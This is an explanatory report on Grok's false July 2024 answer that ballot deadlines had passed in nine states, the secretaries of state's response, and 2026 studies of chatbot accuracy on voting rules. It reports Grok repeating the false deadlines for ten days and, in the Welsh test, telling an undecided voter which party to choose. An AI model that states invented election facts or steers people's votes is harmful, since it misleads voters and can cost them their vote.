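# Grok's false answer on 2024 ballot deadlines and the secretaries of state's letter to Elon Musk

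## What did Grok say about the 2024 ballot, and why was it wrong?

Grok is an artificial intelligence chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter. On 21 July 2024, within hours of President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok told users that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine US states. The deadline had not passed in any of them, but Grok kept repeating the false answer until it was corrected on 31 July. On 5 August, the secretaries of state of five of the nine states, who oversee elections there, wrote to Musk about it. Later that month, X changed Grok to direct people who asked about elections to Vote.gov, the US government's voter information site, as Fernando reported in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* (2024).

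### Grok and its owners

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and writes answers by predicting likely words. It could also draw on posts on X and cite them as sources. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* (Fernando, 2024) quotes his promise at Grok's launch that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In July 2024, only X's Premium and Premium+ subscribers could use Grok, and it came with a disclaimer to verify its answers.

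At that time, Musk's company xAI made the chatbot, and his company X Corp., which the secretaries of state addressed, ran the platform. xAI bought X in March 2025, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion*, and a parent company, XAI Holdings, then owned both, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. xAI took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and in October Sharp (2026) still listed Grok's maker among SpaceX's holdings in *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX*.

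### The answer and what readers made of it

The five secretaries quoted Grok's answer in their letter, which the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. The answer began, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election," and then gave a numbered list of "some of these states": Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

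The quoted answer mentions neither Biden nor Vice President Kamala Harris, whom Biden had endorsed as his replacement. The people who shared the answer connected it to them. *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (Payne, 2024), a Lead Stories fact-check, transcribes an Instagram post of 21 July that reproduced Grok's list. Above the list, the poster wrote in capitals that these were states where Biden's name "can't be removed and no one can be added", and that Democrats had therefore lost more than 130 electoral votes.

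Press accounts went further than the answer the secretaries quoted and attributed to Grok the claim that Harris could not be on the ballot. According to Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say*, Grok told users that Harris had missed the deadline in the nine states and was not eligible to appear on their ballots. CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* referred to false information about her "supposed ineligibility". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) more carefully wrote that Grok had "incorrectly suggested" she could not appear. Her ineligibility was a natural inference from the quoted answer, because a reader who learns on the day a candidate drops out that the ballot deadline has passed will conclude that nobody can take his place.

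Other versions of the answer came closer to saying this outright. Gallagher (2024), in *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election*, reported that Grok listed the same nine states when asked which states' presidential ballot deadlines had passed. In "Fun Mode", a setting for jokey replies, one response described the states as "wondering what to do now that Joe Biden has dropped out". None of the replies Gallagher quoted mentioned Harris.

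### How a nominee reaches the ballot

Voters in a party's primaries choose delegates, most of whom have pledged to support a particular candidate. No one becomes the nominee until the delegates vote, either at the party's national convention or in a roll call before it. The party then certifies its candidates for president and vice-president by formally notifying each state of their names by that state's certification deadline. Election officials then print ballots with those names and begin sending out absentee ballots. In Wisconsin, for example, parties had until 5 p.m. on 3 September 2024 to certify their candidates, and local clerks had until 19 September to send absentee ballots to voters who had requested them, as Karnopp explained in *Deadline has not passed in Wisconsin to replace Biden on the ballot* (2024).

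When Biden withdrew, the Democratic delegates had not yet voted. He had won more than enough pledged delegates to secure the nomination, but he was still only the presumptive nominee. The convention was to run from 19 to 22 August in Chicago, with a virtual roll call likely before it. David Becker, who heads the nonprofit Center for Election Innovation and Research, wrote on X the day Biden withdrew, "Biden is not ON the ballot in any state." The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, later said this "wasn't a hard question", since so many officials and experts had explained it.

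Fact-checkers asked the states about the claim within two days. Payne contacted all nine, and Jindal and Sherman (2024) gathered replies and official statements for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed*. Together they give the following dates.

| State | Deadline in 2024 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 23 August | Originally 15 August |
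| Indiana | 10 September | Noon, Indianapolis time |
| Michigan | One business day after the convention | 26 August, according to Jindal and Sherman |
| Minnesota | 26 August | 71 days before the election |
| New Mexico | 27 August | |
| Ohio | 1 September | Originally 7 August |
| Pennsylvania | 27 August | Date for the state to send candidates' names to the counties |
| Texas | 26 August | For replacing a nominee who withdraws in time |
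| Washington | 20 August | State would accept a provisional nomination |

Michigan's entry is less certain than the others. The convention was due to end on Thursday 22 August, and one business day after that is Friday the 23rd, not Monday the 26th. Texas had two deadlines. The party could name a replacement until the 71st day before the election, but only if the nominee had withdrawn before the 74th day, 23 August.

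The original deadlines in Alabama and Ohio had caused difficulty earlier in the year because they fell before the Democratic convention opened. Alabama's House voted unanimously in May to move its deadline, and Ohio's legislature moved its own in a special session. But the old deadlines, 15 August in Alabama and 7 August in Ohio, had not passed when Grok gave its answer or when the correction came on 31 July, so the answer would have been false for both states even under the old laws.

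Washington had the earliest deadline of the nine, 30 days after Biden's withdrawal. It fell on the second day of the convention, so a strict reading could have caused trouble if the party had waited to choose its nominee in Chicago. Derrick Nunnally, a spokesman for the state's election office, told PolitiFact that officials would accept a letter from the Democratic National Committee naming the party's nominee. Both parties had made provisional nominations of this kind in 2020.

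The poster's claim that nobody could be added to the ballot was wrong under Indiana's statute, which Payne reproduced. On 21 July the Indiana Democrats had no presidential nominee to certify, and their state chair had another 51 days to certify one. Even if the party had already nominated Biden and he had withdrawn before certification, it would have certified his successor in the same way, and the successor's name would have appeared on every ballot. If he had withdrawn after certification, the ballots would still have carried his name, but the state would have counted each vote for him as a vote for his successor.

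Grok had presented the nine states as only some of those affected, so its error extended beyond them. Quartz reported that Reuters had found that no state's deadline had passed by 30 July.

### The legal dispute over replacing Biden

Some Republicans argued that the Democrats could not lawfully change candidates, as described in *Is it really 'unlawful' to replace Biden on the Democratic ticket?* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2024). Hours before Biden withdrew, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that replacing him would be "unlawful in accordance to some of these state rules" and promised litigation. His office pointed to possible challenges in Ohio and Michigan, and to rules in some states that could require delegates to vote for the candidate they were elected to support. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had published a draft memo in June listing Wisconsin, Georgia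 and Nevada as states where it might sue.

Rebecca Green of the College of William & Mary saw "no legal basis for challenge", because the Democrats had no nominee to replace. The political scientist Josh Putnam noted that Arizona and Illinois had laws binding delegates, but that no court had tested them and most states with such laws release delegates when a candidate drops out. The Supreme Court had also held in *Democratic Party v. Wisconsin* (1981) that state law cannot override a national party's rules for selecting convention delegates. Richard Hasen of UCLA, however, thought that laws in Washington and a handful of other states on officials' power to extend deadlines could attract lawsuits, and Brian Kalt of Michigan State University would not predict with confidence what the Supreme Court might do.

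Grok's answer was still wrong. In July 2024 it was open to argument whether a court might eventually block a substitution, but Grok said that deadlines in August or September had already passed, which was clearly false.

### From a paid feature to public screenshots

Only subscribers could use Grok, but screenshots spread its mistake beyond them. The Instagram post appeared on the day Biden withdrew, and Payne's transcription of its full text includes Grok's list but not the disclaimer that subscribers saw. Meta's system for catching false news flagged the post, and PolitiFact rated it false on 23 July.

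Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said his office traced the misinformation to Grok. He told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* that when his staff tried to alert X, they got "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug". The National Association of Secretaries of State, of which Simon was then president, told WTHR that it had also messaged X to say the posts were untrue (*No, it is not too late to replace President Joe Biden’s name*). When Engadget wrote to X's press office, it received the reply "Busy now, please check back later."

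The claim was still circulating a week after Biden's withdrawal. On 28 July, a user of X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system wrote a note rebutting a post on the platform (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The user cited coverage of Grok's error and warned that the chatbot was not a reliable source. Grok stopped giving the false answer on 31 July, ten days after it began, but the correction could not change screenshots already in circulation.

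Named posts, dated fact-checks and journalists' exchanges with X document this much, but the size of the audience is less certain. The five secretaries wrote that the false information had been shared repeatedly, "reaching millions of people", but they gave no view counts and did not explain how they arrived at the figure. It may well be right, since a few popular posts can reach that many people, but it is an estimate by officials pressing a complaint. It also doesn't show how many people believed the false information.

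Grok was not the only source of confusion that week. *No, Democrats have not ‘pre-filled’ 100 million ballots with ‘wrong name’* (Tuquero, 2024) debunked a meme from the day Biden withdrew, before any official general election ballots existed. Some voters who believed that Harris was too late to get on the ballot may never have seen Grok's list.

### What caused the error

Neither X nor xAI is known to have explained the error, so the explanation below is inferred from Grok's answers and from what people were posting at the time.

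In the exchange that Gallagher described, Grok attributed its list to an X post from Sunday 21 July by a conservative pundit, @EvanAKilgore. This attribution is the best clue to the error. It would explain why Grok kept naming the same nine states, since a model inventing a new list for each question would probably have varied it. The pundit may have compiled the list, found it elsewhere, or repeated an earlier answer from Grok. In the last case, Grok would have been citing its own mistake, which a human's post had made more credible.

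Similar claims had been spreading on X for two weeks. Karnopp examined posts from 8 July claiming that the deadline to replace Biden had passed in Wisconsin, and Check Your Fact's *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (2024) rebutted a 9 July post that added Georgia and Nevada. The Heritage memo named the same three states. If Grok drew on X, the idea that deadlines had passed could have come from such posts, but Grok's list of states could not, because it includes none of these three.

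Grok may instead have confused one kind of deadline with another. States set separate dates for primary candidates, independents and the parties' presidential nominees, and "ballot deadline" could describe any of them. One Fun Mode reply advised anyone "planning on running for president" in the nine states to look for a write-in option, which suggests a deadline for candidates to file rather than one for parties to certify their nominees. An Instagram user made a similar mistake, claiming that Washington had already sent out its presidential ballots. Check Your Fact's *Were The Presidential Election Ballots Already Sent Out In Washington State?* explained that those ballots were for an August primary without a presidential contest. Grok may also have linked Alabama, Ohio and Washington with missed deadlines because of news coverage of their scheduling problems that spring, but that would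 explain at most three of the nine states.

Fabrication could account for all nine. Language models produce fluent, specific statements that have no factual basis, and the secretaries wrote that inaccuracies "are to be expected" from such products. Asked about ballot deadlines on a day when many people were discussing them, Grok might have generated a plausible list. The cited post does not rule this out, because Grok could have invented the list on 21 July and then found it again on X. X's records of the first answer, including any posts Grok retrieved to write it, could show whether that happened, but the company has not published them.

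## What did the secretaries of state ask for, and what did X change?

Grok had already stopped giving the false answer when the five secretaries of state wrote to Musk on 5 August 2024. They complained about the error and the delay in correcting it. With three months left before the election, they asked X to direct anyone who asked Grok about US elections to CanIVote.org, the voter information site of the National Association of Secretaries of State. On 21 August, X told them it had made a similar change. Grok directed users to Vote.gov instead, and still answered their questions itself.

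### The letter

In the letter published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, the secretaries rebutted Grok's list and wrote that Grok had repeated the claim for "more than a week". Minnesota's office later went further, saying that X had taken ten days to correct the mistake "even after it learned" that the information was false. But the ten days run from Grok's first answer, and neither document gives the date on which Minnesota's staff first alerted X, so X may have known about the error for less than ten days.

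In the letter's opening sentence, the secretaries wrote that the false information had affected their "37 million constituents". That figure is roughly the population of their five states, not the number of people who saw Grok's answer. They estimated that audience only as "millions of people".

The secretaries asked X for a policy that would cover election questions in general, because correcting one list of states would do little to prevent the next mistake. They accepted that any chatbot would make some errors, so they did not ask X to make Grok free of them. X had likewise warned subscribers that Grok was an "early version" that "may confidently provide factually incorrect information", as Gurley (2024) reported in *The American Prospect*.

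The letter's one concrete request was that X "immediately adopt a policy" of directing Grok's users to CanIVote.org when they asked about US elections. The secretaries cited ChatGPT as a precedent. Its maker, OpenAI, had partnered with their association in 2024 and programmed ChatGPT to direct people with election questions to the same site. They also reminded Musk that on 6 November 2022, shortly after buying Twitter, he had posted that it should become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world".

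### Who signed it

Steve Simon of Minnesota led the effort. He approached his counterparts in the other eight states on Grok's list, and four agreed to sign, according to The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024). Simon, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico and Steve Hobbs of Washington were Democrats. The only Republican was Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's secretary of the commonwealth, whose signature made the group bipartisan, as CNN described it. Josh Shapiro, a Democratic governor, had appointed him. CNN noted that Schmidt was known for refusing to support Donald Trump's attempts to interfere with the 2020 results in Philadelphia.

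The secretaries of state of Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign. Spokespeople for Indiana and Ohio confirmed this to the Post, which reported no reasons, and the offices in Alabama and Texas did not immediately reply. Politics may have made some officials wary, since Musk was supporting Trump and Benson had just opened an investigation into America PAC, a pro-Trump group that Musk backed. But the dispute was over a matter of fact, and Grok's answer was wrong under all nine states' published deadlines.

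### X's reply

Minnesota's staff got the "shoulder shrug" when they reported the error, before the secretaries sent their letter. Simon also told The Washington Post that the response was "dismissive and detached." X did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the letter.

Gurley thought there was no chance that X would join OpenAI's arrangement with the secretaries' association, partly because Musk had filed a new lawsuit against OpenAI on the day of the letter. But in the same article, Gowri Ramachandran, who directs elections and security work at the Brennan Center, said she understood that X was already making "some sorts of improvements" to Grok.

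On 21 August, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada told Simon's office about the change. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) announced that Grok would now direct people to Vote.gov when they used "election-related terms" in a question. According to Fernando, Grok now displayed a line above its answer sending users to Vote.gov "for accurate and up-to-date information about the 2024 U.S. Elections", then answered as before.

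The five signers thanked X, said they hoped it would "continue to make improvements", and called both websites trustworthy. The election notice gave them most of what they had requested, since they had not specified in their letter whether Grok should refer people to an official site instead of answering or as well as answering. The only clear difference was that X chose a different site from the one they had asked for.

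Before X made the change, the Brennan Center had published a commentary welcoming other companies' referrals to official sites but calling such measures "far from sufficient". Fernando pointed out that a link to a voting website did not seem to address the misleading election images people were making with Grok.

It is unclear whether Grok still displayed the notice in 2026. The notice referred to the 2024 elections, so X would have had to rewrite it for the midterms, and there is no known announcement that it did.

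### Would the notice have stopped the error?

If the notice had been in place on 21 July, Grok would still have listed the nine states beneath it, and anyone sharing a screenshot could have cropped the notice out. A user who followed the link to Vote.gov would have had to look further for the deadlines. The site explains how to register, update a registration and vote early or by absentee ballot. For anything specific to a state, it sends people to that state's election website, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency that helped to run Vote.gov. GSA's list of topics does not include party certification deadlines.

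The notice was better suited to a question such as how to register in Ohio, where the link leads quickly to the right office. It also improved on the general disclaimer by giving readers somewhere to check. But it appeared only if X's software detected certain terms in the question, and someone who asked whether Harris was too late to replace Biden might not have used any of them.

Several prominent chatbots had gone further by 2024. Ramachandran told Gurley that when people asked them for election information, they did "not hallucinate an answer" and instead sent the user to an official website. If Grok had recognised the question on 21 July and done the same, there would have been no list to photograph and share. X would not have needed to know the deadlines or foresee that anyone would ask about them. But with this approach people lose the chatbot's correct answers too, and have to search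 a state website themselves. It would also have been hard to reconcile with Musk's promise that Grok would answer questions other systems reject.

A company can also have its chatbot take answers from election data checked by specialists. This would prevent many wrong registration dates and polling hours, provided that the data were current and the chatbot reported them accurately. It would have prevented the July error only if the data had included parties' deadlines for certifying their nominees, with the new deadlines that Alabama and Ohio adopted that year. A database built for voters might well omit these deadlines, since voters rarely need them.

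Of the three designs, only a referral instead of an answer would have prevented Grok's list without special preparation. The notice would at best have made some readers doubt the list.

### Vote.gov and CanIVote.org

The two sites do similar work and differ mainly in who controls them. CanIVote.org helps voters check their registration and find their polling place, and both sites connect people with the officials who run elections where they live. The secretaries' association, whose members come from both parties, runs CanIVote.org. Gurley described it as a joint venture with OpenAI, but according to the secretaries, OpenAI had only agreed to send people there. Simon was the association's president, so he was asking X to promote his own organisation's site.

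X is not known to have explained why it preferred Vote.gov. One argument for the choice is security, since only government bodies can register .gov addresses, and Ramachandran said that such sites "are very difficult to spoof". CanIVote.org lacks that protection. Musk's quarrel with OpenAI may also have made CanIVote.org less attractive to him, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Choosing Vote.gov tied Grok's referrals to the federal government, whose role in elections has since changed a great deal. In August 2024, Minnesota's office described Vote.gov as a government site run in partnership with the federal Election Assistance Commission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The commission is an independent agency that supports election officials and certifies voting equipment, and CISA helps protect election systems. The Vote.gov team had said in *Get to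 know vote.gov* (2023) that it was working with CISA to add material addressing false claims about elections.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission took over management of Vote.gov in 2025, after previously sharing it with GSA, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The commission argued that having one agency in charge would cut costs and make the information more accurate. It counted 3 million visitors to the site in October 2024, the month before the presidential election. It also began redesigning the site with the National Design Studio, a White House office that redesigns federal websites, and expected to launch the new version in 2026. AltNDS's monitoring website, *Tracking the National Design Studio*, lists a working preview of Vote.gov on White House infrastructure in April 2026. The preview may be only a test version, and AltNDS notes that the live site belonged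 to the commission.

In July 2026, President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, and the remaining Republican resigned (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*, 2026). A White House official said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. Trump had wanted the commission to require documentary proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form, but it had declined. Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, reported in October that the staff remained largely intact and were still certifying voting systems. Without commissioners, however, the agency could not make new policy.

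CISA had meanwhile withdrawn much of its help to the states. Votebeat (2026) wrote that the partnership federal and state officials had built by 2018 appeared to have broken down. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center described the loss of training, free services and trust. When his team tested chatbots that year, many of the broken links in their answers led to government pages, including CISA's, many of which the administration had taken down.

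None of these accounts describes a false statement on Vote.gov. The site still had staff, and the states still ran their own elections. But state election officials control CanIVote.org, which gave a chatbot company a much stronger reason to consider sending voters there in 2026 than in 2024.

### Partnerships with election organisations

OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the secretaries' association was essentially a referral arrangement. For the midterms, OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it was working with partners to direct people to reliable voting information. It also said that ChatGPT would add live vote counts from the Associated Press in the United States and Brazil that autumn. ChatGPT would draw these answers from checked data, but the data cover results and not the rules for voting.

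Companies have also turned to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information. Hendrix said its name often came up in connection with technology firms' partnerships, and Norden believed Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was working with it. He valued the arrangement because it encouraged "a little humility", with a chatbot able to tell people that it did not have every answer and where to look.

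Grok had no such partnership in August 2024, according to The Washington Post, and xAI is not known to have formed one since with either the secretaries' association or Democracy Works.

A partnership does not guarantee that voters will reach an official source. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions. The systems directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time, even though OpenAI had been working on such referrals since 2024. The lack of a partnership is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how often Grok sends voters to an official source.

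### Who was responsible for Grok?

The secretaries addressed Musk at X Corp. and called Grok "X's AI search assistant", and X's government affairs office replied. Nobody responsible for safety at xAI, which had built the chatbot, is known to have spoken publicly about the error, which left the explanation incomplete. A government affairs executive could announce a new link, but the people who could explain why Grok had produced the list, or what they had done to correct it on 31 July, worked on the chatbot.

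Simon argued that X could not escape responsibility by presenting itself as a forum for other people's views. He told the Post that "the owner of the public square" had itself introduced and spread the false information. Even if Grok had taken its list from a user's post, X had presented the list to subscribers as an answer from its own product.

The secretaries wrote that X had a "responsibility" to voters, but they cited no law requiring it to act. The Brennan Center found that states' new AI bills had focused "almost exclusively" on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) in political communications, and it urged legislators to also address the wider harm from false information. The federal proposals that Gurley described had the same gap. One Senate bill would have required political advertisements to disclose their use of AI, and another would have banned certain deceptive AI-generated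 audio and images of federal candidates. The Federal Communications Commission had proposed disclosure rules for political advertisements on broadcast and cable. None of these measures would have applied to Grok's answer, because it was ordinary text written in reply to a user's question.

Ramachandran welcomed X's improvements in 2024 but said they did not remove "the need for enforceable rules". X had added the election notice at the request of five officials, whose letter gave them no power to make X keep it. California's AI Transparency Act has since taken effect, on 2 August 2026. Norden told Hendrix that it requires companies to mark the images their tools generate with data identifying them as AI-made. As he described it, that requirement would not cover a false ballot deadline in a written answer.

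## How accurate has Grok been on voting questions since then?

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in January 2024, six months before Grok's error over ballot deadlines, a panel of election officials and AI experts rated 51% of 130 AI answers to voters' questions inaccurate. The AI Democracy Projects, which organised the panel, tested five AI models, but not Grok.

There are no known tests of Grok on voting questions between August 2024, when X added the election notice, and election night. In early 2025, a researcher asked Grok about Germany's upcoming federal election and found that its answers were mostly accurate and relied heavily on news media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*. The most thorough known test of Grok on American voting rules came in 2026.

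### Ordinary questions from voters

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put election questions to six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research organisation. They published the results that September in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They chose ten states, partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits and election disputes. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as how to register or whether somebody else could return a voter's ballot, and five leading questions, each containing a false or disputed claim. Each chatbot answered all 200 questions once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

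The researchers compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts then scored them. An answer counted as accurate if it was current, correct and complete for the question asked. Grok 4.3 met that standard on 66% of the ordinary questions in English, or about 99 of 150. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on 89%, or about 134, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 84%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 64%, 63% and 61%. Grok and Muse Spark, the lowest scorer, differed by only about seven answers, too few to rank one above the other with confidence. But GPT-5.5 answered about 35 more questions accurately than Grok, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

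Grok's other 51 answers were not all false. The analysts marked an answer incomplete if its main point was right but it left out something that could cause the voter to lose their vote. They marked it outdated if it gave an old rule as current, and inaccurate if it contradicted the official rule or invented one. Across the six models, 16% of English answers were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. If Grok followed the same pattern, about 29 of its 51 poor answers were incomplete and about 22 were outdated or inaccurate, though its own mix may have differed.

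Answers were most likely to omit a relevant rule when the question did not mention it. Utah asks voters to put a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, the identification number came up only nine times and the signature check four times.

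The researchers asked what documents a person needs when applying for an absentee ballot in Minnesota, and seven of the 12 answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate. The answers often included an old requirement that the voter's witness be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Minnesota changed the rule in 2024 to accept any US citizen aged 18 or over. A student whose only available witness was a roommate registered in Wisconsin might have concluded from such an answer that she could not vote by mail.

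de la Fuente and colleagues do not say which models made the Minnesota mistake, but their findings for two other states show that Grok gave outdated rules there. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file has a few days to fix the problem. For 2026 the limit was five calendar days after Election Day, which fell on Sunday 8 November. Every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days, which would have run to Tuesday 10 November, two days too late. In Pennsylvania, every model wrongly said in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could by itself disqualify a mail ballot. A federal appeals court had ruled otherwise in August 2025. The Pennsylvania mistake is less dangerous, since most voters who believe it will simply take care to write the date.

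All six models did worse in Spanish. Grok's score fell by 10 percentage points, to about 56%, or 84 of 150 answers. GPT-5.5 lost 7 points, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark each lost more than 20. Omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the overall decline. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

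These scores are only a rough guide to what voters saw. The researchers asked each question once, and the same model can answer differently on another try. They also reached Grok through a direct connection for programmers instead of the consumer app or X. The consumer version may have had a different system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot) and its own election safeguards, so the researchers could not tell whether Grok's users still saw an election notice. Because the researchers had picked difficult states, Grok might well have scored higher across the country.

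### Leading questions

Grok did much better on leading questions, which contained dubious claims about matters such as hacked voting machines, noncitizen voters and mail-ballot fraud. Together the six models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers, which de la Fuente and colleagues noted was in line with the Brennan Center's research. Grok refuted it every time. It was the only model to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. It also sent users to a reliable source in more than 90% of its answers in both languages, compared with about 40% for Muse Spark.

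Grok's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy. A language model scored the answers, and analysts checked only 5% of them by hand. The scoring depended mainly on whether the chatbot rejected the central claim, so an answer could pass with a smaller mistake in it. Most of the claims were old and well known, and fact-checkers had already published rebuttals that a chatbot could find. The researchers warned that the results might not apply to new or purely local claims. Chatbots did somewhat worse in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), where they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average.

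None of the models, including Grok, cited a link to X. On ordinary questions, social media made up 0.2% of Grok's citations and government sources made up more than half. In July 2024 Grok had attributed its list of nine states to a pundit's post on X, so this looks like an improvement. The improvement may not extend to the Grok built into X, which could draw on users' posts more often than the developer version did.

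### Forum AI's test of news and politics

Grok fared worst in a May 2026 study by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots. Its co-founder and chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. *Introducing NewsBench* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both parties helped define a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time, and used them to score 12,542 answers.

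The judges found at least one factual error in 43% of Grok's answers, 41% of Claude's, 25% of Gemini's and 9% of ChatGPT's. On election questions, nearly 52% of Grok's answers had such an error, compared with almost 36% for the four chatbots together, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Anthropic asked to review the data, and xAI did not comment.

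Forum AI grouped election procedures with public opinion, Iran, the economy and AI as topics relevant to voters, so its results do not show that Grok misstated voting rules half the time. The one factual error by Grok that the company describes in detail concerned Iran's armed forces. Forum AI also reported that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but it counted factually correct answers as flawed if they had a partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

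The study also measured political slant. When Grok's answers were not neutral, they leaned right four times as often as they leaned left, and on election questions 76% of its slanted answers leaned right. The other three chatbots' slanted answers on elections leaned left more consistently, at 90% for Gemini, 92% for ChatGPT and 100% for Claude. One prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and another stated that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. An answer from Grok could therefore list the accepted documents correctly and also argue for the law that requires them.

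The AI judges disagreed with the experts in about one case in seven, so the two-point gap between Grok and Claude means little. The gap between Grok and ChatGPT is too large to dismiss for that reason, unless the judges systematically marked down Grok's style of answer.

### The Scottish and Welsh elections

Grok had the lowest error rate in a test that the British think tank Demos ran before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. On 27 March, the researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies, according to Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*. They found factual errors in 34.1% of all answers, but in 8.97% of Grok's. Gemini made errors in 21.8%, ChatGPT in 46.2% and Replika in 56.4%. These percentages fit 78 answers per service better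 than 75, which would mean that Grok made errors in seven.

Some of the mistakes could have kept people from voting. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists a wrong election date, false information about the need to bring ID, an invented candidate and two invented scandals, but does not say which AI services made these errors.

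Grok's low error rate was measured on one day with a small set of questions, and may include some that Grok did not really answer. In Robinson's breakdown, 55.6% of all answers were entirely accurate, 25.3% partly accurate and 8.75% entirely inaccurate. About a tenth are unaccounted for, perhaps because the services declined to answer. A chatbot that often declines will make few errors but be less useful to voters.

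Before the Welsh Senedd election, held on the same day, BBC Wales journalists posed as fictional voters and asked several chatbots, including Grok, about the voting system, local candidates and how they should vote. According to the charity CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026), all the chatbots described the new electoral system correctly. But some put a town in the wrong constituency, and more than one listed people who were not standing there. All of them eventually recommended a party. Robinson writes that Grok told one undecided voter to choose Reform UK, while ChatGPT steered the same voter towards Labour or Plaid Cymru. The accounts give no separate error count for Grok.

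### Why the rankings disagree

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news, based on BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly and GPT-5 85.0%.

| Test | Date in 2026 | What the figures count | Grok | ChatGPT or GPT model |
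|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | February | Correct multiple-choice answers | 95% | 85% |
| Demos | March | Answers without a factual error | 91% | 54% |
| Forum AI | Published in May | Answers without a factual error | 57% | 91% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June | Accurate and complete answers (English) | 66% | 89% |

The two American election studies have more similar results than Grok's changing rank suggests. ChatGPT came first and Gemini second in both, with Grok and Claude well behind. Grok beat ChatGPT in the Scottish test and the BBC news test, whose questions were mostly about specific, current facts, such as who was standing in a constituency or where peace talks would take place. Grok may have been better at finding recent facts than at explaining rules with several conditions.

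The scoring rules probably mattered as much. Someone who asks Grok about voting without ID might get a correct list of documents but no mention of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. De la Fuente and colleagues would mark that answer incomplete, even though it contains no factual error. Forum AI failed an answer for a single false detail, so a long answer had more chances to fail than a short one. Proof News reported that inaccurate answers in the 2024 baseline test were longer on average than accurate ones.

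The BBC news test also used older models (Grok 4 and GPT-5) than the June study (Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5), so ChatGPT's rise may partly reflect a better model. But new versions cannot easily explain why Grok did so well in Scotland and so badly with Forum AI, which collected answers over several months before publishing in May.

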